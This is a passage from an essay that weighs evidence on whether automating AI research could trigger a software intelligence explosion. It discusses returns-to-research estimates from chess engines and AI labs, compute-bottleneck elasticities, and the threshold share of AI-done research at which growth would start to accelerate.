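The direct effect is $1-\beta$, or 0.52 for Stockfish, and the effect through research ability is close to zero. The engine record therefore shows how quickly improvements get harder to find, but not whether an AI that does research could add the 0.48 needed to bring the total to 1.

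AlphaZero, which learned from its own games, is a partial exception, but its chess rating levelled off below perfect play.

Chess also has a ceiling, because engines that almost never lose have little left to gain in Elo. Nobody knows how far AI research can go. Measuring progress in equivalent compute avoids some of this problem, since programmers can still reduce the compute an engine needs after its play is nearly perfect. But chess remains one fixed task. According to Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), most of the recent gain in AI's usefulness has come from new abilities, not from doing old tasks more efficiently.

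A chess record can provide little evidence about returns in capability, meaning the share of research tasks that AI can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) argues that acceleration needs high enough returns in both capability and efficiency. Greater efficiency increases the supply of automated researchers, but if only efficiency improves quickly, people remain necessary for the tasks AI can't do, and growth slows.

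Engine tests also take little compute and have clear results. A test of average length, 60,000 games per change, takes one processor core about three weeks at the shorter time control. Chan, Winter and colleagues note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that training a leading AI system can take three months or more. An AI researcher may not know until training ends whether an idea that worked in a small model also works in a large one. AI experiments may also need more compute as the leading models grow.

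### Estimates for AI research

Eth and Davidson illustrate the two outcomes with a toy model. An AI researcher writes one paper a month. The first two papers double software efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two researchers. In one version (r = 0.63), each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last (2, 6, 18), so the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. In the other (r = 1.71), each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last (2, 3, 4.5), so the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and modelled efficiency reaches infinity after eight months.

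Forethought leans towards an r above 1 for AI. Unlike Epoch AI, it gives the Stockfish estimate of about 0.8 less weight than the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, which is closer to current AI. Either weighting is defensible.

Progress could be fast even with r below 1. Suppose efficiency is doubling every month when AI takes over the research. With r at 0.7 and no loss from duplicated work, each doubling takes about 35 per cent longer than the last, but efficiency rises about 30-fold in the first ten months.

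Newer central estimates of r are also above 1. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill found values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three fields of AI research, with substantial uncertainty. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would increase tenfold in about a year and a half.

AI already speeds up AI research. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a study of Anthropic by METR, an evaluation organisation. METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. It attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI help with writing code, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic commissioned the study and removed some of the most useful evidence from the published version.

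The pace of progress could double whether r is above or below 1. If AI makes researchers twice as productive but each further gain in AI adds less, progress speeds up but does not keep accelerating on its own. Lambert (2026) takes a similar view in *Lossy self-improvement*, arguing that self-improvement is real but will not lead to a fast takeoff. Chan and colleagues agree that productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, but think newer systems are probably getting close.

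### Whether compute would hold research back

All the estimates of r assume that more AI researchers can speed up research even if the compute for experiments stays fixed. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, to measure how easily one input, such as researchers, can replace another, such as compute. If $\sigma$ is above 1, extra researchers can make up for scarce compute, for example by designing better experiments. If it is below 1, fixed compute limits how fast research can go, however many researchers there are.

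Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated $\sigma$ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and compute as prices changed between 2014 and 2024. Their basic model gave 2.58, which would allow an explosion if r is above 1. Another model, in which research depends on the number of experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs, gave −0.10. $\sigma$ can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If $\sigma$ is zero, extra researchers add nothing without more compute, and an explosion would require $\beta$ to be below zero, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case, even a constant number of human researchers could produce an explosion.

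The estimates rest on only 27 observations, and the low one is especially doubtful. Whitfill and Wu lacked data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance. Training compute also appears on both sides of the regression, so much of the regression's close fit is automatic.

Davidson thinks the bottleneck is real but weaker than evidence from other industries suggests. If researchers and compute start with equal weight and $\sigma$ is below 1, unlimited researchers can speed up progress by at most a factor of

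$$2^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

An estimate of $\sigma$ = 0.7 for US manufacturing gives a maximum factor of about 5. Forethought argues for a $\sigma$ between about 0.83 and 1 in AI research, which makes the maximum at least 32. One reason is that experiments need less compute as algorithms improve, so a laboratory can run more of them at a given level of ability on the same hardware. Davidson also notes that the number of near-frontier experiments the world's compute could support had fallen over the previous ten years, because training runs grew faster than the supply of compute. If those experiments were essential, software progress should have slowed.

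He puts the chance of a software explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10 to 40 per cent. He defines a software explosion as a rise in effective training compute of at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without new hardware.

Chess engine records can't settle this either, because nobody has sharply increased the number of people or AI systems proposing patches while keeping the number of testing cores fixed. AI-written patches could soon make that experiment possible.

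### A threshold without a jump

Smooth returns in game engines are evidence against a sudden leap in ability, but not against growth that switches from slowing to accelerating. Eth and Davidson say their argument relies only on ordinary improvements feeding back into research.

The Jones equation shows where the switch would occur. Suppose that a fixed number of humans and a growing number of AI systems do the same kind of research, and that AI contributes a fraction $s$ of the total effort. A 1 per cent rise in efficiency then raises total effort by $s$ per cent. This speeds up progress by $\lambda s$ per cent, while the greater difficulty slows it by $\beta$ per cent. Growth therefore accelerates once

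$$s > \frac{\beta}{\lambda} = \frac{1}{r}$$

AI reaches the threshold when it does 83 per cent of the research if r is 1.2, and 53 per cent if r is 1.9. If r is below 1, even full automation does not reach the threshold.

The change at that point is hard to see. With the exponents from the table and an AI share that starts at 10 per cent, growth slows until efficiency has risen 18-fold and AI does two thirds of the research. By then the growth rate has fallen to 57 per cent of its initial value, and it starts to rise only after that. Someone extrapolating the record up to the threshold would predict a further slowdown. In practice companies also hire more researchers and buy more compute, which could hide the slowdown and make the change even harder to see.

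Chan and colleagues report that, with only high-level human supervision, AI completed 1 per cent of research and development work at Anthropic in March 2026 and 26 per cent in August. This share is not the same as $s$, because some tasks matter far more than others, but its rise shows how quickly $s$ could change.

Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, to explain what such a switch looks like. Each time the operators pulled a control rod out another six inches, the neutron level rose and then levelled off. After they pulled it out a further twelve inches, the level kept climbing and doubled every two minutes. Each neutron was then producing an average of 1.0006 new neutrons, just above the threshold of 1. The level doubled that slowly only because a few neutrons appear with a delay. Without the delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same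 average. The pace of self-improvement would similarly depend on how long each round of research and training takes, as well as on r.

Steady progress can also cause a jump in usefulness, as Felten showed in a later post on the blog Freedom to Tinker (2018). Suppose a machine's error rate on some task halves every two years while the human rate stays the same. The machine is of no use until it matches people, but it provides half of its maximum benefit within the next two years and three quarters within four. Felten meant this as an argument for scepticism, since the benefit levels off once errors are rare. But if the task is part of AI research, the same jump would quickly raise AI's share of the work, even though its ability had been improving at a constant rate.
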